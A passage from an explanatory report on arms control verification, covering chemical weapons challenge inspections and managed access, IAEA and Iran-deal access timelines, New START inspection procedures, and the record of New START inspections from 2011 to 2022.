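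In the example, the host learns the location at 8 a.m. on Tuesday but need not record anything until 8 a.m. on Wednesday, so it could send out truckloads of drums unrecorded in those 24 hours. The inspectors might not be at the gates until Thursday morning, so for the next 24 hours the only record could be the host's own. Tucker reports that the OPCW considered such self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility".

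Even then, inspectors are not allowed to search people, vehicles entering the site or private cars leaving it. During one trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, a change of shift sent dozens of vehicles through the gates at once. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. This made sense if the evidence was a bulk chemical, but an employee could have driven home with the production records.

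### Managed access

Once inside, the inspectors must still negotiate what they may see, under the rules of managed access. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", but it may take into account its constitutional rules on searches and private property, and may protect national security. It may not use any of these to conceal a violation.

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists measures that a host may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons:

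- removing sensitive papers from offices;
- covering displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- logging off computers and switching off instruments that display data;
- limiting sample analysis to whether chemicals on the convention's control lists, or their breakdown products, are present;
- random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms inside a sensitive building;
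- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

The list is open-ended, so a host can propose other measures. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that anything it covers, closes or withholds has nothing to do with the accusation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

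Suppose the owner of the pharmaceutical plant is developing a new drug in its pilot plant, a small production line for testing processes, and fears that competitors will learn the process. The host covers the control panels, logs off the computers and asks the team to wait at the door. The team accepts on condition that one inspector walks through and looks at every vessel. The host won't remove a sheet covering one large vessel, but it lets the inspector take a wipe sample from the outlet and shows purchase records for the chemicals that went into the vessel. If the sample is clean and the quantities match the plant's output of medicine, the host has answered much of the accusation without revealing the drug process. If it refuses the sample and the records as well, it has probably failed in its duty, and the team can say so in its report.

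A host can abuse random selective access more easily than the name suggests. In the workshop's fictional inspection, the host lets the team into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, drawn by room number. If one room contains the evidence, the team has a one in three chance of drawing it. On the way out, the team leader asks to see what looks like a high-security area, and the host refuses because it was not in the draw. Some of the experts considered this an improper use of the method, which they thought works best for places that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Several argued that the team should first have walked through the building with all the doors open and then picked its five rooms. The treaty text supports them because it refers to buildings "of their choice", meaning the inspectors' choice.

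No neutral party is on site to settle such disputes. The host cannot impose a measure without the inspection team's agreement, but it controls access to the site. The host's own law can also delay access. In the United States, an owner who refuses to admit inspectors can make the government obtain a criminal warrant, and if a site has three owners who all refuse, the government needs three warrants.

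### Eighty-four hours inside

No citizen of the requesting or inspected state may serve on the team. In the workshop's fictional case, the OPCW sends 30 inspectors and six tonnes of equipment on commercial flights. Seats are scarce, so four inspectors fly ahead and the rest land a day later on three other flights. The host counts its deadlines from the arrival of the first four, which helps the inspectors, but it refuses to let those four leave the airport until the others arrive.

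Inside, the team works around the clock in shifts. Small groups watch the gates while others interview staff, audit records and take samples. The experts at Tucker's workshop thought inspectors were unlikely to find filled munitions. They put the most weight on anomalies, such as purchases of a chemical that the plant's products do not require.

Chemical analysis is slow. The team's portable laboratory takes four to six hours to unpack and calibrate. The OPCW estimated that a team could take and analyze at most seven samples on site: two from soil or surfaces, two or three of liquids, and one or two of waste water. To have results before leaving, inspectors should take the samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends, which means within the first 36 hours. They therefore need to know early which building matters, and a larger perimeter makes that harder.

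Software that protects trade secrets limits the analysis further. It has five settings, and the strictest shows the chemist only whether the sample contains a chemical on Schedule 1, the convention's list of chemical weapons agents and their closest precursors. If the precursor in the example is on Schedule 2, which covers other precursors that have some civilian uses, the strictest setting would not reveal it. The team would have to negotiate a more open setting beforehand, since it cannot easily change the setting on the same machine later. The software would not identify a new agent that is on none of the lists at any setting, so the team would have to send the sample to an outside laboratory.

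Computer records are another weak point. In 2002 the OPCW did not recruit specialists in forensic computing, so its inspectors could examine a hard disk only as far as their own knowledge allowed.

A host can obstruct an inspection while appearing to help. In the fictional case, the host sends all the workers home, supposedly to give the inspectors more freedom. The inspectors can then interview only the manager, and they lose time because the keys to several buildings are hard to find. The host also refuses to allow samples from a group of waste drums and offers treated waste water instead. The team finds no listed chemicals and leaves with its questions unanswered, and the host claims the accusation was frivolous.

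### The observer and the reports

The requesting state's observer can follow the inspection, talk to his embassy and make recommendations, which the team may ignore. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, the host may refuse an observer, but the final report must record the refusal. Hosts have reason to be wary because an observer does not share the inspectors' duty to keep secrets. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect. The mock host shut him in a small room for the whole inspection, and he called a press conference to accuse the host of concealing essential information.

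The treaty requires a preliminary report within 72 hours of the team's return to its normal place of work, though Tucker counts the 72 hours from the end of the inspection. The team shows the host a draft of the final report within 20 days, and the host can ask the OPCW not to circulate confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report, due ten days later, goes to all members. It must describe what the inspectors found, how much access and cooperation they got, and how far this let them do their job.

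The Council then considers whether a violation occurred, whether the request was within the scope of the convention, and whether the requesting state abused its right. If the state did abuse it, the Council can consider making it pay some of the costs. The report's assessment of access is the main protection against a host that is courteous to inspectors but shows them little. If the report lists every vessel the host covered and every room it kept locked, other governments can judge the host's conduct even if no sample tests positive.

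### How much delay is too much

IAEA inspectors can get in much faster. The Additional Protocol, which many states have added to their IAEA safeguards since 1997, gives them "complementary access" on 24 hours' notice. If they are already visiting a nuclear site, they can ask to see any other place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The agency must normally give the state a chance to answer its questions first, unless waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit. The agency's rights are narrower at locations the state has not declared as part of its nuclear program. Inspectors go to these mainly to take environmental samples, and if the state cannot admit them, it must try to satisfy them at nearby places or by other means.

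The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a 24-day limit for resolving disputes over IAEA access to undeclared sites. Iran and the agency had 14 days from the agency's request to reach agreement. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight participants, including Iran, had seven days to decide by at least five votes what Iran should do. Iran then had three days to comply. Where Iran raised no objection, the ordinary 24-hour notice under the Additional Protocol still applied. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

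Whether 24 days is far worse than the chemical convention's five depends on what the inspectors are looking for. A delay is tolerable if it is shorter than the time a host needs to remove the evidence, and some kinds of evidence are much harder to remove than others. Uranium particles get into floors, drains and ventilation ducts, and uranium decays so slowly that waiting does not get rid of it. In 2003 Iran kept IAEA inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for several months and refurbished the building in the meantime. When the inspectors took samples that August, they still found particles of enriched uranium.

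Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary who negotiated the deal's technical terms, similarly argued in its defense that Iran could not reliably clean up nuclear material in 24 days. Critics replied that some work on a bomb, such as tests of conventional explosives or computer modeling, involves no nuclear material and leaves much less behind. Both arguments are sound, the first for work that uses nuclear material and the second for work that does not.

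The pharmaceutical plant has evidence of both kinds. Its managers could delete files or carry away a logbook within minutes of the notice, so even two hours would be too long to protect those records. Drums of the precursor could be gone by Tuesday evening, before the inspectors land. Dismantling a production line and hiding the parts would take longer and might look suspicious on satellite images. Residues are the hardest to remove, because nerve agents and many of their precursors break down into compounds that can persist in soil for years. Five days would probably not be enough to clean the pipes, the drains and the ground around the building. Under this timetable, inspectors would therefore have a fair chance of showing that the plant made the precursor, but a much poorer chance of showing how much it made or where the product went. The operator of an AI data center could stop a computation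 and delete its records within minutes, so none of these notice periods would be short enough there without some record that the operator could not alter.

### What practice inspections have shown

Officials have had no real challenge inspection to study, so they have had to learn from exercises. By 2002 South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland had also held them. John Walker, a British Foreign Office official, presented the lessons of trials at British government sites to Tucker's workshop. The most encouraging was that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided", as long as the host prepares the site carefully. This counts against the fear that inspections would expose military secrets, which led to the 1991 retreat from "anywhere, anytime".

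The British also learned how hosts and inspectors should behave. Hosts did better when they answered fully wherever no secret was at stake, because this built trust for when they had to refuse. But when a host seemed too helpful, the inspectors suspected it was steering them. Walker advised hosts to find out answers they did not know rather than guess. He advised inspectors to follow paper trails and not to focus too much on their equipment.

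Exercises elsewhere exposed more basic problems. In a mock inspection in Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three-quarters of what they heard. The hosts' opening briefings varied widely in quality. Some of the best came from chemical companies during routine inspections, and some of the worst from American military sites, which tended to reveal as little as possible.

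These trials are better evidence about protecting secrets than about catching cheats, because the British exercises were meant mainly to find ways of protecting sensitive information and the hosts were not hiding real weapons programs. The teams had about ten people, compared with 30 in the workshop's scenario, so the exercises hardly tested whether the OPCW could move a full-sized team and tonnes of equipment to a distant site in time.

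### How a host prepares

The Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program is a standing US organization that helps sites prepare for foreign inspectors. It began in 1990 as a service for defense contractors who expected Soviet inspectors under START, the US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. In 1991 the Pentagon extended it to military sites and other treaties. The Department of Defense instruction *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) describes the program's work as security education, analysis of what inspectors could learn at a site, and specialist teams that visit on request. The National Security Agency advises on protecting information systems, and the Defense Intelligence Agency contributes analysts. The department issued a newer edition of the instruction in 2018.

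The program also advises private companies with defense contracts. A contractor could have trade secrets, classified military work and other customers' material in the same building, and its managers may never have met a foreign inspector. They need to decide in advance which rooms to close, what to cover and what to offer to show instead, because five days is a short time to work this out from nothing.

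The Department of the Air Force's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Treaties and Agreements* (2026) requires the Air Force to send a team of treaty and security specialists to the base within 12 hours of formal notice of a challenge inspection. If the OPCW gives only the minimum warning, the team sets out by the time the inspectors land and can reach the base more than a day before them. The team deals first with the perimeter, then with recording departing vehicles, and then with the inspection mandate. The first specialist to arrive takes charge until the appointed chief gets there.

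The Department of the Air Force also requires an exercise on inspection activities every two years and one on the inspection timetable every three years. Every three years, at least one training event must take place outside the continental United States and one at a government-owned site run by a contractor.

A government that was breaking the convention could train its staff in the same way. A team that has practiced covering a secret aircraft coating before inspectors arrive could cover a chemical reactor just as quickly, and the inspectors would see the same sheet. But they can test what the host offers in place of a full view. An honest host can have a purchase record or a safe sampling point ready, while a host that has prepared only the sheet will find it harder to explain why it has nothing else to show.

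## How a New START inspection was carried out

Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010 and brought into force on February 5, 2011, the two countries settled the boundaries of inspection sites in advance. Within 45 days of signing, they had to exchange diagrams of every site open to inspection, and the line on each diagram was the boundary. In a chemical challenge inspection, the host and the inspectors can spend days arguing over the boundary. Part Five of New START's protocol and an annex on inspections also set how long each step could take, how many inspectors could come, what they could bring and how close they could stand. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the US government's explanation of the text for the Senate, goes through these rules one by one.

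### The numbers that inspectors checked

New START gave each country seven years to get within three limits:

- 1,550 warheads, counting those on deployed missiles and one for each deployed heavy bomber;
- 700 deployed land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers;
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

A missile counted as deployed while it was in its silo, on its truck or in its submarine tube. It became non-deployed when crews took it out, even for maintenance. The limit of 800 also covered empty launchers, because a country with many spare silos could load them quickly and exceed the other two limits.

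On deployed missiles, each re-entry vehicle (the part that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere) counted as one warhead, even if it held a conventional weapon. Each bomber also counted as one warhead, though some American bombers could carry 20 cruise missiles. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) calls the figure of one arbitrary. The total of 1,550 was therefore a fairly exact count for missiles but gave little indication of how many weapons the bombers could deliver.

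Counting the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile was new. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, every missile of a given type counted as carrying the same number of warheads, usually the most it had been tested with. This rule could greatly overstate the total. In the last START I data exchange, in July 2009, the United States was counted as having more than 5,900 deployed warheads, while the Pentagon's own figure was below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010).

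The two governments exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their weapons every six months, and notified each other of changes in between. Each side had to tell the other within five days of taking a missile out of its silo, and had to give 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fueled missile left a factory.

Every missile and heavy bomber also carried a unique identifier, a serial number that its owner could not change after declaring it. Russian missiles travel in closed canisters, so the number had to appear on the canister too, where inspectors could read it. The treaty did not limit how many missiles each side stored, but it required them to stay at declared sites. If inspectors found a missile at a site other than the one listed for it in the database, that was a violation.

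An inspection checked a small part of this declaration. The head of the treaty office at an American missile base said the purpose was "to verify the data we've told them" (Williams 2018, *Russians are coming*). The check worked because the host had to give a warhead number for every missile at the base before the inspectors chose one to look at. Suppose a commander had secretly put extra warheads on five of his 50 missiles. He would have to hand over a list with five false figures before he knew which missile the team would pick. Each side could make ten such inspections a year, too few to cover the whole force but enough to make a false list risky.

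Since these visits went only to declared sites, inspectors could find an undeclared missile only if it was at one of them.

### From notice to movement freeze

The treaty allowed each side ten Type One inspections a year, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two inspections a year, at sites with only non-deployed weapons. The table gives the time limit for each step of an inspection, using the example of an American team making a Type One inspection of a Russian base with missiles in silos.

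| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 32 hours before landing | The United States gives notice that a team is coming, without naming the site |
| Landing | Russian escorts meet the team at the point of entry and examine its equipment |
| Within 4 hours of landing | The team leader names the site and the type of inspection in writing |
| Within 1 hour of the time for naming the site | The movement freeze starts at the base |
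| Within 24 hours of the time for naming the site | Russia brings the team to the base |
| Within 1 hour of reaching the base | The briefing ends, and the team leader then chooses a missile |
| No fixed limit | The team counts the re-entry vehicles on that missile |
| 24 hours, plus up to 8 if both sides agree | The team inspects the rest of what it may see at the base |
| Within 24 hours of returning to the point of entry | The team leaves the country |

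The notice period was therefore about a day, compared with about five days for an undeclared site under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Russia brought the inspection team late, the team's leader could cancel the inspection without losing one of the ten visits.

The early freeze probably mattered more than the short journey. After that first hour, the base could not send out missiles or any closed vehicle or container large enough to hold one. Crews could not open silo doors, start removing missiles from silos, or start fitting or removing re-entry vehicles. They could do such work in an emergency, but the inspection team could then cancel the visit and use it later.

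Russia as a whole had more warning than any one base. It knew at least 32 hours ahead that inspectors were coming, and it could narrow down their destination because each country had two points of entry, each serving a fixed list of sites. A government that wanted to use this time to hide something would have had to do so at every site on the list where there was something to hide.

An inspection team had up to ten members, all citizens of the country that sent them, and they worked in groups of at least two. Each side kept a list of up to 300 approved inspectors. The host could remove someone from the list only for specific reasons, such as a criminal conviction, an earlier expulsion or a breach of the inspection rules. This prevented a host from rejecting the most experienced inspectors without cause.

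American teams had staging posts at Darmstadt in Germany and Yokota Air Base in Japan, and had practiced with mock inspections at home. Slides from the US training program, *New START Inspection & Escort 101*, include photographs of a practice inspection at Barksdale Air Force Base and of an American team at Ulan-Ude, the point of entry for eastern Russia.

Many of a country's missiles may be away from base at any time, on trucks in the forest or on submarines at sea. Once the team leader had named the base, an escort had to say how many of its missiles or bombers were there. The leader could choose another site served by the same airport, or go home without using up a visit, if fewer than 50 percent of a land base's missiles, 30 percent of a submarine base's missiles or 70 percent of an air base's bombers were present. This prevented a host from using up the other side's quota by emptying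 its own bases.

A host could also temporarily exempt a site in exceptional circumstances, such as a natural disaster or an air base's part in a military operation unrelated to US-Russian rivalry. Both governments had agreed that exemptions should be rare, but the host only had to give notice through diplomatic channels and explain its reason.

### Counting re-entry vehicles

At the base, the escorts had an hour to give a safety briefing and hand over current figures in writing. These covered the deployed missiles of each type, the re-entry vehicles on each missile, the total for the base, and the empty launchers and stored missiles. The team leader then chose one missile in writing, and could also choose one silo that the host had declared empty.

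The escorts had to take the team to the silo, which might be a long drive away. Inspectors could confirm that they were at the silo they had chosen by comparing the position on a satellite navigation receiver with the coordinates in the database. The host decided when to open the silo door. Inspectors could watch it open and had the right to keep the rim of the silo in sight from then on, normally from no more than 50 meters away.

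At this stage, a crew with six re-entry vehicles on a missile declared to carry three might try to remove some of them or substitute the front section of another missile (the top part, where the re-entry vehicles sit). The annex therefore gave inspectors a series of rights that together covered the whole move.

The host could show inspectors the front section in the silo, next to it, in a vehicle or in a building set aside for the purpose. If the host chose a building, inspectors could check every vehicle that came near the open silo for hidden re-entry vehicles. After the crew lifted off the front section, a few inspectors could each look down at the top of the missile for up to three minutes to confirm that the whole section was gone. The inspectors could look inside the transport vehicle before and after the trip and keep it in sight on the way. They could also search the building for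 spare re-entry vehicles and watch or seal its doors.

The crew could then work out of sight while it removed the missile's nose cover (the shroud) and covered the re-entry vehicles to hide their exact shape. Inspectors had the right to see these covers beforehand, and could measure rigid ones but not soft ones. The covers were not allowed to make it hard to count what was underneath.

After this preparation, which could take hours, each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look at the covered front section from no more than five meters away. If the host had declared three re-entry vehicles, the team should see three. Afterward, the inspectors could check under the shroud and around the room for any re-entry vehicles the crew had removed.

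### Showing that an object was not a warhead

A missile can also carry decoys or ballast, which did not count toward the limit. If the host declared such objects, it had to satisfy the inspectors that any or all of them, as the team leader chose, were not nuclear. The host could choose to do this with a neutron detector, since plutonium gives off neutrons.

According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the team first took two readings of the natural background at least 50 meters from the missile. If they averaged more than 450 counts, the team had to try another place. Otherwise, it used the average to calculate a comparison number. The inspectors then chose a point on the object, and the detector took two readings there from between seven centimeters and two meters away. If these averaged no more than the comparison number, the object was considered non-nuclear.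 Any higher result went into the report. The host could put up shields to keep out neutrons from nearby re-entry vehicles, as long as the shields did not stand between the detector and the object.

The treaty counted a re-entry vehicle regardless of its contents, so inspectors never had to make the much harder measurement of whether it contained a nuclear warhead. Neither country had to let the other measure the radiation from a real warhead, which could have revealed something about its design. The burden of proof also fell on the host, which wanted the object left out of the count and could make sure that a genuine decoy passed the test.

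### The rest of the base and the report

Some inspectors could check the base's maintenance building while others watched the silo, or the whole team could check it afterward. They compared the missiles stored there, and their serial numbers, with the declaration. They could also look into any container, vehicle or room large enough to hold a missile, meaning at least 97 percent of the length, width, height or diameter of the smallest item the treaty covered at such a site.

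In the United States, that item was the first stage of a Minuteman III, because the Air Force stores these missiles in separate stages. In Russia, it was the canister of a complete missile. Russian inspectors could therefore open smaller containers than American inspectors. Neither side could use this rule to search for spare warheads, which are much smaller than either item, and the treaty did not limit warheads in storage.

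If the inspectors found a missile in a silo that the host had declared empty, they could count its re-entry vehicles as well as those on the missile they had picked.

The visit ended with a report in English and Russian. It listed what the host had declared and what the team had seen, with diagrams, measurements and photographs. The team leader could add doubts, the host could add explanations, and representatives of both signed. The team reported facts and left the two governments to judge whether the host had broken the treaty. Inspectors could not make the findings public unless both governments agreed.

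The team could go on to a second site without returning home if its leader had announced this when naming the first one. Only one inspection could take place in a country at a time. Rex Ellis, the treaty official at the F. E. Warren missile base in Wyoming, told Williams that Russia had to carry out about one inspection every three weeks to use all 18. Any of them could be at his base, so it had to be ready all year.

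### Submarines, bombers and storage sites

The other inspections followed the same timetable up to the briefing but differed in what the team could choose and how long it could stay.

| Inspection | What the team checked | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missile base (Type One) | The warheads on one missile; one empty launcher or shelter; stored missiles | None for the warhead count; 24 hours for the rest |
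| Submarine base (Type One) | The warheads on one submarine missile; one empty tube; stored missiles | The same |
| Air base (Type One) | The nuclear weapons on up to three bombers; the numbers and types of bombers | 30 hours |
| Storage, loading, repair, test and training sites (Type Two) | The numbers, types and serial numbers of non-deployed weapons | 24 hours |
| Sites of destroyed or converted weapons (Type Two) | Whether the owner had made the weapon unusable for its nuclear role | Usually 12 hours |

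At a submarine base, the freeze kept missile submarines within five kilometers of the coast and out of dry dock. The host could move the chosen submarine to a special berth, but only on the surface and in full view of the inspectors. The inspectors could look for stored missiles anywhere inside the marked boundary, whereas at a land base they could search only the maintenance building.

At an air base, inspectors compared the weapons on up to three bombers with the host's declaration. They normally expected to find none, and the result did not affect the warhead total, since each bomber counted as one warhead regardless of what it carried. The useful part of the visit was confirming how many nuclear bombers there were. Escorts also had to say where each absent bomber was. At some bases, inspectors could check that bombers converted to conventional weapons still could not carry nuclear ones.

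Type Two inspections served mainly to track missiles outside their launchers and to confirm that the owner had destroyed weapons it had removed from the count. Inspectors did not count re-entry vehicles on these visits. Twice a year, a country scrapping solid-fueled missiles had to collect the remains at the elimination site, so that the other side could see at least half of a year's total in two visits. Inspectors could also return to formerly declared sites to check that no one was using them again for banned purposes.

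Seals made inspections easier at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, where the United States stored old bombers, some of them wrapped against dust and heat. The United States had to hold a planned demonstration, which the treaty called a one-time exhibition. Russian inspectors looked inside the weapons bay of one wrapped bomber of each type, then put tamper-proof seals on the bays of all the wrapped bombers. On later visits they only had to check the seals, and could look inside a bay if its seal was damaged.

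### Protecting secrets on both sides

The rules for protecting secrets resembled managed access, but the two countries had agreed on them before any inspector arrived. Inspectors could speak to base staff only through their escorts. The host supplied the inspectors' telephones and controlled the lines. Only the host could take photographs, at the inspectors' request, and personal electronics could not be used at the site.

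The team brought simple tools such as measuring equipment, flashlights and seals. Escorts examined the tools each time they entered the country and could impound anything they thought could serve another purpose. The host provided the satellite navigation receivers. To guard against tampering, the team tested the receivers at the airport against agreed reference points, then sealed them in a container until the team reached the silo.

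The inspecting side brought its own radiation detectors by default. The host might worry that a foreign device would secretly record more than neutrons, so it received a sample set in advance and had 30 days to accept or reject it. The host could also partly dismantle the sets brought for inspections, which were then kept at the airport in tamper-proof containers. Before an inspection, the team checked the containers and tested a detector with a known neutron source. The two governments could instead agree to use the host's detectors, with similar checks because inspectors might worry that those detectors would miss neutrons.

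Covers had caused difficulties under START I, because a cover that hides the shape of a warhead may also hide how many warheads there are. Under that treaty, Russia agreed to extra measurements, closer visual checks and seals for the cover on its SS-25 missile, so that American inspectors could confirm how the crew had fitted it. New START's detailed rules on covers dealt with the same problem.

### Where disagreements went

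If inspectors saw something they could not explain, they first asked the escorts. If the answer did not resolve the question, the inspectors could require the host to photograph the object or building, and the picture went into the inspection report. The governments could then take the question to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body for disputes and practical problems.

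The commission was to meet at least twice a year, and either side could call a session and put any relevant question on the agenda. Its work was confidential. It could settle compliance questions, approve new equipment and make technical changes to the protocol without a full treaty amendment. A country also needed the commission's consent to shrink an inspection site, unless it had demolished a building.

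But the commission had only two members, so it could not decide anything unless both agreed. The chemical convention's Council, by contrast, can find against a member over its objections, as it did with Syria in 2020. If Russia and the United States still disagreed after talking, each had to decide for itself whether the other had broken the treaty and what to do about it. Confidentiality probably made it easier to admit a mistake or change a procedure, but it left the public with little idea of what the two sides had argued about.

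### Was New START weaker than START I?

START I allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, and New START allowed 18. American critics objected to this reduction. They also argued that ten warhead checks a year were too few and that New START had dropped some of START I's monitoring. *New START and Verification* (2011), a defense of the treaty from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, answers each objection.

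The main reply was that each Type One inspection combined two START I inspections, one to check how many missiles were at a base and another to count the re-entry vehicles on a missile. On that view, ten Type One inspections were equivalent to 20 older ones, and the eight Type Two inspections brought the total back to 28. US inspectors also had fewer sites to visit, with 35 in Russia compared with about 70 in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan under START I. Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there would be "almost twice as many inspections per facility, per year".

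| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Sites | about 70 | 35 |
| Inspections per site a year | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| The same, counting each Type One as two | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Mullen's claim depends on the double counting. Without it, the increase is about 29 percent. The increase also reflects site closures, most of which had nothing to do with New START's inspection rules. START I's 28 inspections, spread over the same 35 sites, would also have come to 0.80 per site. It is fairer to conclude that inspectors under New START could collect about as much information per site as they would have by then under START I, with fewer trips.

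Even that assumes one visit doing two jobs is as good as two visits. It is as good for collecting figures, but a host hiding an extra missile at a base would have had fewer unannounced arrivals to fear. But each warhead check had become more demanding. Under START I, inspectors only confirmed that a missile carried no more than the maximum for its type, whereas under New START the number had to match the declaration for that missile. If the limit for its type was three, a missile declared with one re-entry vehicle but carrying two would have passed under the old rule.

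The critics had a better case over Votkinsk, the Russian plant where American inspectors arrived under the INF Treaty and stayed under START I to watch mobile missiles leave the factory. New START replaced them with the 48-hour notice, which let the United States point its satellites at the right place. The Center replies that the Bush administration had left permanent monitoring out of its 2008 proposal, and that the old fear of large hidden stocks of spare missiles had faded. But American negotiators evidently still saw some value in the monitoring, because the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that they tried to restore it and Russia refused. A notice helps only if Russia sends one, while inspectors at the gate would also have seen an unannounced missile. Russia would still have had to keep such a missile away from satellites and from every declared site that inspectors might visit.

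The complaint about telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, was weaker. START I's count used the most warheads each missile type had carried in tests, and the two sides needed telemetry to establish that number. New START instead counted the re-entry vehicles on each missile, so they no longer needed telemetry for verification. They still agreed to exchange it for up to five launches a year as a gesture of openness.

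Some critics pointed to Russia's record under START I. In 2005 the US government reported that a significant number of old compliance disputes remained unresolved. In 2010 it reported that Russia had kept within the treaty's central limits for all 15 years. The two reports are compatible because most of the disputes concerned how to carry out inspections and other procedures, and a country can break those rules without exceeding the limits on weapons.

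START I also allowed "suspect-site inspections", which New START dropped. The U.S. Department of State's *Annex 8 Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists them among the inspections for which teams could bring equipment. Unlike a challenge inspection, a suspect-site inspection could not be used at a place that a government had only just begun to suspect, because START I specified three such sites for each side.

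New START had no list of suspect sites. If American analysts had suspected that Russia was hiding missiles in a warehouse that had never been declared, inspectors could not have gone there. The United States could have watched the warehouse with satellites, which Russia had agreed not to obstruct, and raised the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

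## How many inspections took place from 2011 to 2022, and how they ended

American and Russian teams carried out a combined 328 inspections under New START. The first took place in April 2011 and the last no later than March 2020, so there were no inspections for nearly six of the treaty's 15 years. Neither country had inspected the other for more than two years when Russia closed its sites to inspectors in August 2022. People often date the end of inspections later than 2020. When the treaty expired in 2026, for example, Fox News reported that Russia had stopped allowing inspections in 2023, the year it suspended the treaty.

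### A full quota for nine years

The figure of 328 inspections comes from a State Department overview, as relayed in the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. It fits the treaty's quotas only if both countries made every inspection they were allowed for nine years. Each could make 18 a year, so together they would have made 324 in that time. Four more in February and March 2020, after the tenth treaty year began on February 5, bring the total to 328.

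The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) confirms this for the first year, when each side made all 18 inspections. The table *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* (2012) lists 14 American and 12 Russian inspections by October 18, with almost four months of the second year left.

By early 2019 the two countries had made 294 inspections under New START, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*. The treaty allowed at most 288 in its first eight years, so at least six took place after February 5, 2019. The two countries together normally made about six in two months, so they can have missed few of the inspections allowed in earlier years. The Federation adds that each side had made three inspections since September 2018. If that is right, the total had already reached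 288 by September 2018, and neither side had missed any of its allowed inspections.

| Treaty year | Inspections by both sides | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2011–12) | 36 | 36 | State Department: 18 each |
| 2 (2012–13) | 36 | 72 | State Department: 26 by October 18; the rest inferred |
| 3 to 8 (2013–19) | 216 | 288 | Inferred from the total of 294 in early 2019 |
| 9 (2019–20) | 36 | 324 | Inferred from the final total |
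| 10 (2020–21) | 4 | 328 | Inferred from the final total; none after March 2020 |
| 11 to 15 (2021–26) | 0 | 328 | Pause, refusal and suspension |

Over the treaty's whole life the two sides could have made 540 inspections, so they used about 61 percent of their quota.

Eighteen inspections a year is about one every three weeks for each side. The first year was more hurried because inspections could not begin until April 6. The State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011) announced the arrival of the first American team in Russia on April 13. By August 4 the two sides together had conducted only eight inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. They conducted the other 28 over the next six months, about one a week.

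The two countries also roughly matched each other's inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters in February 2012 that when Russia announced an inspection, the United States would announce one about a day later. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the second year opened with teams from both countries arriving at the same time, though the United States was two inspections ahead that October.

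Each side had a right to 18 inspections, whether or not the other used its quota. Matching the other side's number of inspections probably helped keep them from seeming accusatory. But it also encouraged both governments to think of access as an exchange, and in 2022 Russia argued that it should not have to admit American inspectors while its own could not travel.

Inspections continued through an earlier crisis over Ukraine. In March 2014, as Russia was taking over Crimea, an unnamed source in the Russian Defense Ministry said that Moscow would stop admitting inspectors. In May, the US House of Representatives voted to block 2015 spending on the treaty until Russia complied with other agreements. *New START Treaty*, a timeline from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, records both episodes. Judging by the totals, neither threat prevented any inspections.

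### The dispute over converted launchers

The longest-running dispute concerned American launchers that no longer counted toward the limits. In April 2014 the Pentagon announced that it would convert 56 Trident missile tubes on its submarines, four on each boat, and end the nuclear role of 30 B-52H bombers. Under the treaty, launchers and bombers no longer counted once they could not deliver nuclear weapons.

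Russia complained that it could not verify that the United States was unable to return these launchers to nuclear use. It wrote to the US Congress about this, a step the Federation of American Scientists calls unprecedented. The United States answered that it had followed conversion rules that Russia had accepted, and the treaty did not require a conversion to be irreversible.

In March 2021 the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed. If the 86 launchers and bombers in the 2014 plan had still counted, the total would have been 886, which is why Russia pressed the point.

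Inspectors could examine a converted tube and describe the work done on it, but they could not settle how hard the work would be to undo or how hard the treaty required it to be. Those questions fell to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where neither side could overrule the other, and the two sides were still discussing them in 2019.

The American answer fits the treaty's text better, which did not require the permanence Russia was asking for. But Russia's military concern was reasonable, because launchers that a shipyard or air base could restore are a reserve, much like the hidden stocks of spare missiles that worried American officials during the Cold War.

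The earlier conversion of American B-1B bombers went more smoothly. In 2011 the United States held an exhibition to show that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and B-1Bs then stopped counting toward the treaty's limits. The later conversions were probably harder for Russia to accept because they covered only part of each force. Other B-52Hs kept their nuclear role, and a submarine with four converted tubes still carried Trident missiles in its other tubes.

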